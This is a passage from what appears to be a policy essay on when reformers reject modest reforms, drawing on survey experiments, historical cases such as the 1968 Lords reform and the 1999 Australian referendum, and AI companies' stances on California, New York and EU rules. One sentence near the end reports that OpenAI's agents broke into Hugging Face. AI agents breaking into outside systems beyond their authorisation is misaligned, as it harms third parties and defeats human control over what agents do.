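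The survey also differs from real politics in its timing. Most respondents decided on both policies within about five minutes, whereas years may pass between a modest law and a serious attempt at a stronger one. By then many voters will have forgotten the first law, which would weaken the effect. Others may have seen it fail and become more willing to try something stricter, or have come to assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. Surveying the same people again months later could begin to separate these possibilities.

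Studies of private behaviour have had mixed results. Werfel (2017) found that reminding people of what they had done to save energy reduced their support for government action on climate change. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely hinders support for climate policy and can increase it. People who think they are doing their part may decide that they have done enough, or that they are the sort of person who supports climate laws. These studies are less directly applicable to AI governance than the nudge experiments, because the small step in them is a private action and not a public policy. They do suggest that small steps do not automatically make people complacent.

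### Worry about AI

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a related claim, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In one version, such talk feeds hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting rush then made people worry about existential risk.

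Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether messages about existential risk from AI distract people from its current harms. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read such messages became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Worrying about one danger of AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

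The review notes that this does not settle what happens inside institutions. Legislatures have limited committee time and foundations have limited budgets, so one topic can crowd out another even if everyone involved still cares about both. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, also cited in the review, argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible in this way.

The finding doesn't contradict the nudge experiments, because a message about existential risk gives people another problem to worry about, while a nudge gives them something that looks like a solution. Advocates who fear complacency are worried about apparent solutions, so Hoes and Gilardi's result offers them little reassurance about a weak AI law.

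Researchers could adapt the nudge design to AI fairly easily by replacing the green nudge with a voluntary commitment by developers. They could ask four groups whether the government should license powerful models, varying what each group hears first. The first group would hear that the largest companies have promised to report safety incidents, and the second would not hear about the promise. The third would hear about the promise and also that breaking it carries no penalty. The fourth would hear about a company pledge on an unrelated subject.

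The effect may be smaller for AI governance than in the climate experiments. A carbon tax raises the respondent's own bills, so a cheap alternative gives her a welcome excuse to avoid it. A licensing law would mostly impose its costs on AI companies, and a respondent who doesn't expect to pay has less need for an excuse. But the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax by about 8 points whether or not the tax was described as painful, so personal cost may matter less than this argument implies.

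## Historical cases of reformers who opposed a reform

Four cases from Britain, Australia and the United States give some idea of what happens in the decades after reformers reject a real law, something experiments can't show. But the reformers in each case had several reasons for rejecting it and often disagreed among themselves.

### Abolitionists and the House of Lords

In 1968 most members of Britain's upper house, the House of Lords, had inherited their seats, and the Conservatives had a permanent majority there. The Lords could delay most bills for a year and could veto subordinate legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws. Harold Wilson's Labour government proposed a reform based on talks with the Conservative and Liberal leaders. Future heirs would not get seats. Existing hereditary peers could still attend but would lose their votes unless they received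 life peerages. The Lords would be able to delay bills for only six months, and the House of Commons could overrule them on subordinate legislation. The Lords backed the plan by 251 votes to 56, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

Many Labour MPs wanted more than this reform. Green (2019) reports in *The Parliament (No. 2) Bill* that 131 of them had voted in June 1968 for a bill to abolish the Lords. Michael Foot, who called himself a "fervent abolitionist", led Labour resistance to the reform.

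Foot admitted that the gains the government listed could not simply be dismissed. But in a February 1969 speech, he argued that the bill would reduce the Lords' powers on paper and greatly increase them in practice (Hansard, 1969). He thought a respectable chamber would often use the powers that one full of hereditary peers was too embarrassed to use. His colleague William Hamilton had made the same argument the previous November (Hansard, 1968). Hamilton was also suspicious because Alec Douglas-Home, a former Conservative prime minister, thought the deal was good for his own side. "It cannot please us both," Hamilton said. That would be true if the parties were dividing a fixed amount of power, but a change that both sides consider an improvement does please both.

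Foot also worried about entrenchment. He said he would have objected less strongly if he had believed the reform was temporary, but Parliament had also introduced the 1911 Act limiting the Lords' powers as a temporary measure, and it was still in force. He had a point, since Parliament had promised in the 1911 Act to create a second chamber on a popular basis and, as Pack notes in *The concessions behind the 1911 Parliament Act*, still hadn't done so a century later.

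An abolitionist could hold out against reform because an absurd House of Lords would be easier to abolish later. An abolitionist could also prefer an absurd House of Lords because it did little harm in the meantime. Foot relied mostly on the second reason in his speech. Two other Labour MPs, John Mendelson and Emanuel Shinwell, voted for abolition in June 1968 and by November wanted to leave the Lords as it was.

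Foot feared that the reform would last. His main ally, the Conservative Enoch Powell, wanted no change at all and saw "no intelligible gain" in the plan. "One step and all is marsh," Powell told the Commons. He thought the Lords had authority because it had always been there, so he feared that once Parliament redesigned it, later parliaments would keep redesigning it until only one chamber was left.

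The bill passed its second reading, the main vote on its principle, with a majority of 150, but its opponents then stalled it in committee by prolonging the debate. After nearly nine days the Commons had approved only the preamble and five of the twenty clauses, and the government's chief whip expected the rest to take another 24 days. In April 1969 Wilson dropped the bill, saying that other legislation had to come first (Hansard, 1969).

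Popular accounts credit Michael Foot and Enoch Powell with blocking the Labour government's 1968–69 bill to reform the House of Lords. Green argues that their filibuster would have failed if more Labour MPs had cared enough to stay late and vote to end the debates. Many Labour MPs disliked giving the prime minister more seats in the Lords to hand out, or thought the government should be dealing with the economy.

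The abolitionists came fairly close to getting a different bill. In March 1969 Wilson suggested replacing the reform with a bill that only cut the Lords' powers, but he withdrew the idea because it would have been just as big a surrender to his own backbenchers. When a Labour MP asked for such a bill in May, Wilson replied that the reform might already be law if the MP had not delayed it (Hansard, 1969).

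Five years later, a peer complained in Hansard (1974) of a "deadly silence" about reform since 1968. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of the roughly 750 hereditary peers but let 92 stay temporarily, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. In 2012 another government abandoned a wider reform bill after it too had comfortably passed its second reading, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The House of Lords*. On 29 April 2026 the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* excluded the remaining hereditary peers, and the New Law Journal reports that the government expects to reform the rest of the chamber in steps.

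So hereditary peers kept their votes for about thirty years longer than they would have under Wilson's bill, and Parliament still hasn't created the single chamber that Foot wanted and Powell feared. It did take a second step after removing most of the hereditary peers, but only 27 years later.

Foot opposed the bill and gave a reason about later outcomes, but he doesn't clearly meet the first condition because he thought the bill would strengthen the Lords in practice. That belief would explain his opposition even if he had no plan to hold out for abolition. Powell clearly fails the first condition because he saw no gain. Buisseret and Bernhardt interpret the left's resistance as holding out, which may fit some of the abolitionists but doesn't fit Foot's speech very well.

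### Direct election and the Australian republic

In November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen with a president chosen by Parliament. A constitutional convention had debated the question for almost two weeks the year before. The Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 referendum reports statistics* records that delegates considered direct election, appointment by a special council and election by Parliament, and recommended a model in which the main parties would agree on the president.

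Some republicans, including the former independent MP Ted Mack, wanted the people to elect the president and campaigned for No alongside the monarchists. The official No case called the proposed model "untried, unworkable, undemocratic and elitist", according to an extract on the Museum of Australian Democracy's page *1999*. The museum's *Vote no to the politicians' republic* describes a campaign badge bearing the slogan in its title. Monarchists and direct-election republicans could both agree with these statements. That was convenient for the campaign, but it makes its supporters' motives harder to tell apart.

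The direct-election republicans also had reason to vote no because a later referendum might then offer the model they wanted. If this one passed, Parliament would have the power to choose the president and little reason to give it up.

The proposal lost with 55% voting No, and only the Australian Capital Territory had a Yes majority. Higley and McAllister (2002) point out in *Elite division and voter confusion* that most Australian voters nevertheless favoured a republic. They attribute the result to a complicated choice without clear guidance from the parties, which left republicans divided over how to choose the president.

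A country can want a republic and still reject every particular version of it. Suppose the voters divide as follows, in invented percentages:

| Voters' first choice | Share | Yes to a president chosen by Parliament | Yes to a directly elected president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| President chosen by Parliament | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Directly elected president | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 45 |

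Here 65% want a republic, but both models lose by 45 to 55. The 20% who want direct election and vote No on the parliamentary model might prefer the monarchy to that model, so they would be rejecting something they consider worse than what they have. Or they might prefer any republic to the monarchy and be waiting for a better offer. Only in the second case would they be rejecting an agreed improvement, and they would cast the same ballot in both cases.

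In the real referendum, the national vote would have been tied if about one in eleven No voters had switched to Yes. A constitutional change also needs a majority in at least four of the six states, and the proposal won none of them. Republicans who voted No could well have decided the result, though commentators also gave other explanations. LawGovPol's *Case study* lists the choice of model, Prime Minister John Howard's support for the monarchy and a better organised No campaign.

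Australia has not held a second referendum on a republic. LawGovPol reports that the movement cooled after the defeat and that the issue didn't come up again under Prime Minister Howard, who left office in 2007. More than 25 years after the defeat, the direct-election republicans have neither their own model nor the one they rejected.

The public campaign doesn't meet the first condition, because it presented the model as a bad one. Voters who wanted any republic but held out for direct election would meet the first three, and probably the fourth if distrust of politicians wasn't enough to explain their vote. Such voters probably existed, but it is unclear how many.

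### A carbon tax in Washington State

Initiative 732, which Washington State put to a vote in November 2016, would have taxed carbon emissions at $15 a ton in the first year and $25 in the second, with gradual increases after that. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax by one percentage point, nearly abolishing a business tax for manufacturers, and paying a rebate to low-income working families. The group behind the measure, founded by the economist Yoram Bauman, hoped that returning the revenue would attract conservatives.

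Much of the environmental movement wanted a carbon price that would also pay for clean energy, public transport and help for the communities most exposed to pollution. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and minority groups, was preparing such a proposal. The state chapter of the Sierra Club took the position "do not support", which it distinguished from both neutrality and opposition. The Washington State Labor Council urged a No vote.

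Few of these critics denied that a carbon tax would reduce emissions. They objected mainly to how the initiative would use the revenue. State officials estimated that the package would cost the budget several hundred million dollars over its first six years, which threatened schools and other services, though Bauman's side disputed the estimate. The critics also complained that the drafters had not properly consulted communities of colour. They had a further reason to wait because a better initiative might soon follow.

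The initiative lost, with about 59% voting No. Nearly one in six No voters would have had to switch to reverse the result. In 2018 the coalition put its own carbon fee on the ballot, with the revenue going to clean energy and affected communities. Even with the movement's support, that measure also lost, with about 43% in favour, compared with 41% two years earlier. The comparison is rough because oil companies paid for a much larger campaign against the second measure, but the first would probably still have lost with a united environmental movement behind it.

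In 2021 the state legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits. Much of the revenue goes to the kinds of projects the coalition had wanted. The programme began in 2023, about five and a half years after the tax would have started, and in 2024 voters rejected a repeal by a wide margin. Of the four cases, this is the one in which people who refused a modest measure came closest to getting the larger one. The tax might have made the later law seem unnecessary to legislators, or they might have built on it.

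The Sierra Club chapter does not meet the second condition, since it withheld support without formally opposing the initiative. The Labor Council opposed it, but fear of budget cuts is enough to explain that, so it does not meet the fourth. An activist would qualify if they accepted that the tax and the use of its revenue were an improvement, and voted No only to leave room for the coalition's measure. Such people are hard to find because of the public arguments about money.

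### The 2009 climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, often called Waxman-Markey, would have set a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits under it. It aimed to cut the emissions it covered to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. Large environmental organisations such as the Environmental Defense Fund supported the bill. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it in the form that reached the House floor, as did the climate scientist James Hansen, who wanted a carbon fee with the money returned to the public.

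Some of these opponents did not think the bill was an improvement. Greenpeace said that its targets were far too low and that its subsidies would encourage new coal and nuclear plants. Dennis Kucinich, a left-wing Democrat who voted against it, said that it might make the problem worse. Critics also disliked the large number of offsets, which let polluters pay for cuts elsewhere. They objected too to the bill's limits on the Environmental Protection Agency's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases, which would have been an immediate loss for anyone who valued that power.

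Other objections were about a reform's later effects. The group that Buisseret and Bernhardt cite feared that reform would lead to complacency. Kucinich also argued that a weak bill would lead to weak policy in future.

The House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 because they couldn't find 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Most of the senators they still needed were Republicans, or Democrats from states that depended on coal or industry. Activists who thought the bill too weak had little influence over those senators, so their refusal to support it probably made no difference.

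The fear of complacency was never properly tested, because the law did not pass. Even without it, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming dropped from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011, during a deep recession and a fierce partisan fight over climate policy. An advocate who opposes a weak law to preserve public pressure has to allow for that pressure fading even if the law is defeated.

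Congress has not passed a national cap since. The Obama administration's 2015 power plant rules never took effect because the Supreme Court suspended them in 2016. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy, and in 2025 a new majority cut many of them back. A later Congress might also have cut back a permit system, although companies that held valuable permits would have had a reason to defend it.

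The group that feared complacency meets the second and third conditions. It meets the first only if it would have called the bill better than nothing, leaving aside the bill's effect on later politics. Greenpeace and Kucinich do not meet the first condition, by their own account of the bill.

### A Conservative reform in 1867

Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 may have been a concession that opponents of an earlier reform made to forestall further change. In 1866 the Liberal government proposed giving the vote to about 400,000 more men. The Conservatives and a group of dissident Liberals defeated the proposal, and the government resigned. The Conservatives then took office without a majority and passed the Act, which went much further than the Liberal proposal. It gave the vote to most male heads of household in the towns and roughly doubled the electorate in England and Wales, to about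 two million.

Historians disagree about why the act passed, and not all of them support Buisseret and Bernhardt's reading of it as a concession meant to forestall further reform. Royden Harrison, in *Before the Socialists* (1965), gave much of the credit to working-class agitation. Crowds had broken down the railings of Hyde Park in July 1866, and the following May the Reform League, which wanted votes for all men, held a huge meeting there despite a government ban. Maurice Cowling, in *1867: Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967), explained the act mainly through manoeuvres inside Parliament, where Benjamin Disraeli wanted to beat the Liberals and keep his party in office. Gertrude Himmelfarb stressed ideas, arguing that Conservatives could accept working-class voters because they expected many of them to be loyal to the traditional order.

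Only Harrison's account fits a forestalling concession well, and even that account is hard to reconcile with the sequence of events. A party that wanted only the smallest reform that would end the agitation should have let the 1866 bill pass, but the Conservatives defeated it and then enacted a bigger one. Writing the bill themselves did give them more control over constituency boundaries, which they used to keep many town voters out of the county seats where the Conservatives were strong.

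If Disraeli did mean to settle the question, he succeeded only for a while. The Conservatives lost the election of 1868, and in 1884 a Liberal government extended the household vote to the counties. All men over 21 got the vote only in 1918, along with many women over 30. The 1867 act can be seen as delaying full male suffrage by half a century or as a step towards it. The Reform League treated it as a step, accepting the gain and continuing to ask for votes for all men, so the League doesn't meet the second condition.

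### When the winners of partial reform block the rest

Reformers who refuse a small step often say that it will create interests opposed to the next one. Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998), a study of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after communism, provides the best-known evidence that this can happen. Many economists at the time expected the main threat to market reform to come from its losers, workers who would lose jobs and savings well before growth returned and would then vote the reformers out. If they were right, reforming governments needed protection from voters.

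Hellman tested this with the reform scores that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development gave each country in areas such as privatisation, prices, trade and banking. He compared them with measures of political competition, including how often governments changed and whether they were coalitions. Governments that faced more competition had gone further with reform. When voters removed reformers, their successors rarely reversed the reforms. Countries with more secure rulers tended to stop at partial reform. Income inequality had generally grown most in countries with partial reforms.

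Hellman concluded that the main obstacle to further reform was the people who had gained most from its early stages. Suppose a government frees foreign trade but still holds the domestic price of oil at 10 when the world price is 100. Anyone with an export licence can make 90 on each unit. If the government then frees the domestic price, it rises to nearly 100 and the profit almost disappears, so an exporter who supported the first reform opposes the second. Hellman found similar behaviour among bankers who profited from financial instability, managers who stripped assets from firms they had come to control, and local officials who kept new competitors out of their markets.

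These winners wanted the economy to stay half reformed, and they didn't usually want communism back. Their goal was different from Foot's or Powell's, and more profitable for them.

The data can't fully separate the effect of political competition from that of other factors. The countries with competitive elections also tended to be closer to western Europe and to hope to join the European Union, which gave them another reason to complete their reforms. Partial reform also didn't always last. Bulgaria had only partly reformed and was in deep trouble in the mid-1990s, and after a financial crisis in 1996–1997 it elected a government that took reform much further.

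Reformers can still use Hellman's result to check whether a partial reform creates income that the next reform would take away, which would give the people earning it a reason to oppose that next step. An AI law that let only a few approved firms carry out safety audits would create such income, since those firms would lose money if a later law opened the market or replaced them with public inspectors.

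### How Social Security grew

The US Social Security Act of 1935 at first promised pensions to retired workers in commerce and industry but left out farm workers, domestic servants and the self-employed, among others. Some campaigners wanted far more. Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed paying $200 a month to almost every American over 60 who agreed to retire and spend the money within the month. Clubs supporting his plan had spread across the country by the time Congress voted on the Act.

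Congress then expanded the programme repeatedly. It added benefits for wives, widows and children in 1939. In 1950 it covered about ten million more workers and raised benefits by an average of 77%. It added disability insurance in 1956 and Medicare, which provides health insurance for older people, in 1965. In 1972 it made benefits rise automatically with prices.

The early beneficiaries had nothing to lose from most of these steps. A retired factory worker's pension didn't shrink when farm workers joined, and new members paid contributions for years before they drew much out, which helped the programme's finances in the short run. Hellman's exporter, by contrast, had a reason to oppose the next reform, because it would have taken away most of his profit.

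Franklin Roosevelt had also designed the programme to be hard to repeal. Workers paid a payroll tax towards their own pensions, and he reportedly said that this meant "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". This helped people who wanted pensions to grow, because later Congresses could build on what was already protected.

Townsend's movement kept campaigning for larger old-age benefits after the Social Security Act passed, and Edwin Amenta argues in *When Movements Matter* (2006) that it sometimes helped raise them. But Congress never adopted Townsend's plan. It expanded benefits under the 1935 design, in which they depend on past earnings. A campaigner whose long-run goal was an equal payment to every old person could fairly say that Social Security had made that less likely.

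Some of Medicare's planners saw insurance for the old as a first step towards insurance for everyone, which the United States still doesn't have more than sixty years later. Congress did extend Medicare to many disabled people, and other programmes cover many of the poor. But once the elderly had their own insurance, they had less to gain from a universal system and some reason to fear sharing money and doctors with everyone else. The same country, and some of the same officials, also produced a partial reform that kept growing.

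### Which refusals people remember

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often refusal works. Historians and journalists retell the story of Foot and Powell because they made an entertaining pair, but almost never mention legislators who wanted more and voted for less, even in the same episode. When the Commons voted on the plan for the Lords in November 1968, 47 Labour MPs voted against it and 41 abstained, by Green's figures. Even if all 88 were among the 131 who had voted for abolition in June, 43 abolitionists neither voted against the plan nor abstained. Party discipline explains much of that, since the leadership had instructed its MPs to support the plan.

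The sample is also biased towards measures that failed. When a measure passes over the objections of people who wanted more, as Social Security did, the objections look unimportant in hindsight and few people study them. Rejecting a modest reform also looks wise when a larger one follows, even if the larger one would have come anyway. In Washington State, the Climate Commitment Act depended on Democratic control of the legislature, which may have had nothing to do with the defeat of the carbon tax.

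The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened if these reformers had chosen differently. Foot wanted abolition, and a chamber of appointed peers with a fresh mandate might have been even harder to abolish than the one he defended. The hereditary peers stayed until 1999, and those three decades of delay are evidence that his refusal had a serious immediate downside. They are much weaker evidence about whether it made abolition more or less likely, which is what he needed to estimate.

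A researcher could do better by collecting modest ballot measures that passed or failed by a point or two across many states, and comparing how often each state adopted something stronger in the following ten years. States on either side of the margin should be similar on average, so a consistent difference later would probably be due to the measure itself. A few dozen close votes would be a small sample, and the method would miss bills that legislators kill in private. It would also estimate only the effect of a measure passing. To use that estimate, an advocate would need to judge how likely her refusal to support a measure is to stop it.

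## AI developers on state laws and the European code of practice

Unlike the reformers in the historical cases, who wanted more than the measures they rejected, AI developers and their investors usually want less, or want a different government to make the rules. If they reject modest rules for long-run reasons, they should resemble the developer in the two-period example, which fears a tolerable rule that it can't later repeal. The clearest evidence would be a company that calls a safeguard sensible, or already practises it, but opposes a law requiring it because of what that law might lead to.

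### A law requiring what companies already did

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. McKay reports in *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* that it would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks before release and to be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, describe it honestly to the public and undergo outside audits. The state attorney general could have gone to court before any harm occurred, and a developer's liability for harm would have depended partly on how good its protocol was.

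In an August 2024 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that it, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks similar to these protocols. The three companies were therefore using the bill's central safeguard before any law required it.

Anthropic had earlier offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they adopted many of its amendments, it told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs and that the compliance burden looked feasible. It also urged officials not to use the law for unrelated goals, and it feared that people would come to associate catastrophic-risk rules with burdensome or illogical ones. Someone who wants strong regulation could reasonably reject a clumsy bill out of the same fear, because a backlash might make a better bill harder to pass. Anthropic itself bargained over the bill rather than opposing it.

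OpenAI did oppose the bill. Writing to Wiener the same day, OpenAI (2024) supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks. But OpenAI hardly objected to the safeguards themselves, and its main objection was to who would impose them.

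That is close to the decisive evidence, but OpenAI never said that the bill was better than no bill. A company can also weaken a voluntary safety framework when it becomes inconvenient, and SB 1047 would have taken away that freedom. OpenAI may have wanted to keep it, as the developer in the model does. But the bill would also have exposed the company to lawsuits straight away, and its letter doesn't show which concern mattered more.

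Other opponents' reasons are easier to classify, because they concern the bill's direct effects. Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta also argued that the bill would discourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because developers can't control what others do with the copies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, complained about the burden on start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government should regulate AI but said these requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Eight groups, including NetChoice and TechFreedom, signed the letter announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto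 AI Bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, which Newsom later vetoed.

### Transparency laws in three states

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the liability rules, audits and shutdown requirement. It requires certain frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

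Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that competition might tempt companies to cut back their voluntary safety programmes, and that a law would hold all of them to the same minimum. So a company may be willing to give up the freedom to drop a safeguard if its rivals do too. Meta called the law a positive step. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to count developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

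Andreessen Horowitz came closest to rejecting SB 53 for long-run reasons. When Newsom signed it, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, praised its thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI, and said its biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead, which could leave start-ups facing fifty different sets of rules. Most start-ups are far below the law's revenue threshold, so the direct costs to them don't explain this objection well. However, the firm has also invested in OpenAI, which is well above the threshold, and McCune praised some provisions without saying that the law was better than none.

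A "patchwork" of state laws is one of companies' most common complaints. One state's reporting law costs a large developer very little, and most of the cost comes if other states pass different ones. Opposing the first law for this reason is therefore a slippery-slope argument in which other legislatures take the later steps, though people usually treat it as an argument about cost. The fear is plausible, since the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption.

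If companies object to state laws because the rules conflict, they should accept a second state law that matches the first. New York provides a partial test. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "stupid, stupid" state bill, so he didn't think it was an improvement. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it much closer to SB 53 and cut the top fine to $3 million. She signed it in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

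OpenAI has since also backed Illinois's SB 315. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI groups the three state laws as common frameworks that emphasise transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risks. It therefore does not meet the condition of opposing the measure in all three states.

OpenAI's acceptance of the amended New York law is consistent with the company objecting more to conflicting rules than to regulation itself. But the amendments also weakened the law, which may be why OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI's response to a strict law that several states copied word for word would help distinguish between the two explanations.

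OpenAI's support also casts some doubt on its 2024 argument that states shouldn't regulate frontier models at all. It may have changed its mind as Congress continued to do nothing, or it may have objected more to SB 1047's liability rules than to a state making them.

### Voluntary audits that might not stay voluntary

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, regulate the people who audit AI systems but don't require developers to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to be independent of the companies they examine and, from January 2029, to register with the state. SB 813 lets the state designate better-qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. A developer that passes an audit may be able to use it to reduce its liability in court.

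An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as an immunity shield against claims for personal injury and property damage caused by certified models. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even that version, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, presumably for different reasons. By July 2026 the bill no longer included the shield and would have set up a state standards commission. AI safety groups supported this later version and various technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

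One of those associations, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), made an argument much like a slippery slope. BSA represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. On 24 August legislators removed the proposed commission from SB 813 and clarified that audits were voluntary. The next day, BSA (2026) welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill. It warned that because courts could treat an audit as relevant evidence, companies might feel obliged to get one, which would turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation".

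BSA's argument is better than most of its kind because BSA identifies a mechanism and who would make the later decisions. BSA also proposed a remedy, a clause under which the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence or fault. This resembles Volokh's suggestion of making a first step acceptable by firmly limiting the next one.

But BSA had other objections that the clause would not have resolved. It considered AI auditing too immature, the required qualifications for auditors too vague, and a separate California system inferior to international standards. It had already objected to the immaturity of auditing and the risk to global standards a year earlier, in *US* (2025), a letter about AB 1405. These reasons are enough to explain its opposition to SB 813, even if it had no fear about where voluntary audits might lead. BSA also never said that the bill would be better than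 having no audit rules.

Fifteen days after BSA's letter, OpenAI endorsed both bills. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer federal rules on independent assessment but that California could help establish a system in the meantime (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The legislature had already passed the bills, and Newsom signed them the same day (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing them that late, but the endorsement does show that a trade association's letter does not always reflect what its members want.

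Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing designated auditors inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Anyone who had warned that voluntary audits were only a beginning could cite the order as evidence.

The laws may not have caused this next step, though. The public had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and Newsom might have gone just as far without SB 813. But the new law gave him a category of approved auditors to send in, which made the step easier to propose.

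### Signing all, part or none of the European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

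A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and prove compliance in some other way. Signing makes that proof easier but commits the company to the code's detailed interpretation of the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's requirements, and warned that it would throttle frontier AI in Europe. Meta had published its own framework for managing frontier risks five months earlier, so it was another company that practised a version of the safeguard and refused the rule. But Kaplan thought the code was worse than the Act alone, which means Meta wasn't rejecting something it considered an improvement.

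xAI's decision is more revealing, because it could accept some parts and refuse others. If it had mainly feared that modest safety rules would grow into strict ones, the safety chapter was the one to avoid. It signed that chapter and left out copyright and transparency, calling the copyright provisions overreach and saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. This looks like an ordinary objection to the direct effects of those rules, which bear on what material a company can train on and what it must disclose about its models.

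Google signed the code of practice, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

The refusals closest to the pattern compare as follows:

| Refusal | Called the measure an improvement? | Opposed it? | Gave a reason about later outcomes? | Are other motives insufficient? |
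|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | No, supported only its aims | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz, SB 53 | No, praised some provisions | Criticised it | Yes | Unclear |
| BSA, SB 813 | No, welcomed the amendments | Yes | Yes, among others | No |
| Meta, European code | No | Refused to sign | Partly | No |
| xAI, two chapters of the code | No | Refused to sign them | Partly | No |

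None of these developers clearly rejected a measure it agreed was an improvement, because none called the measure better than the default. A strategic opponent would avoid saying so even if it believed it. There is some evidence that developers and safety advocates agree on what measures should contain. According to Saxena, US Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing.

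### Supporting a modest rule to prevent a stricter one

A developer could also support a modest rule as a concession to forestall stricter ones. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory national rules is the most obvious candidate. Lehane asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting from the few companies at the frontier. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and reported that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed. The industry had changed its tone before. Axios (2025) noted in March 2025 that leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China.

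The timing fits a concession fairly well. Public alarm was growing and the midterm elections were two months away. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and thus before the newly elected members arrived. If OpenAI expected them to be stricter, then under the Buisseret and Bernhardt model it should have been keen to settle early. But unfinished bills die at the end of a Congress, so anyone who wanted a law quickly would have set the same deadline. Lehane's own explanation was the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors tend to like predictable rules.

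A company's behaviour after a modest rule exists is better evidence. OpenAI's 2025 request to Newsom is weak evidence of forestalling, because the company cited its signature on one modest measure to argue that it should be exempt from another. But a wish to avoid duplicate paperwork would explain the request just as well.

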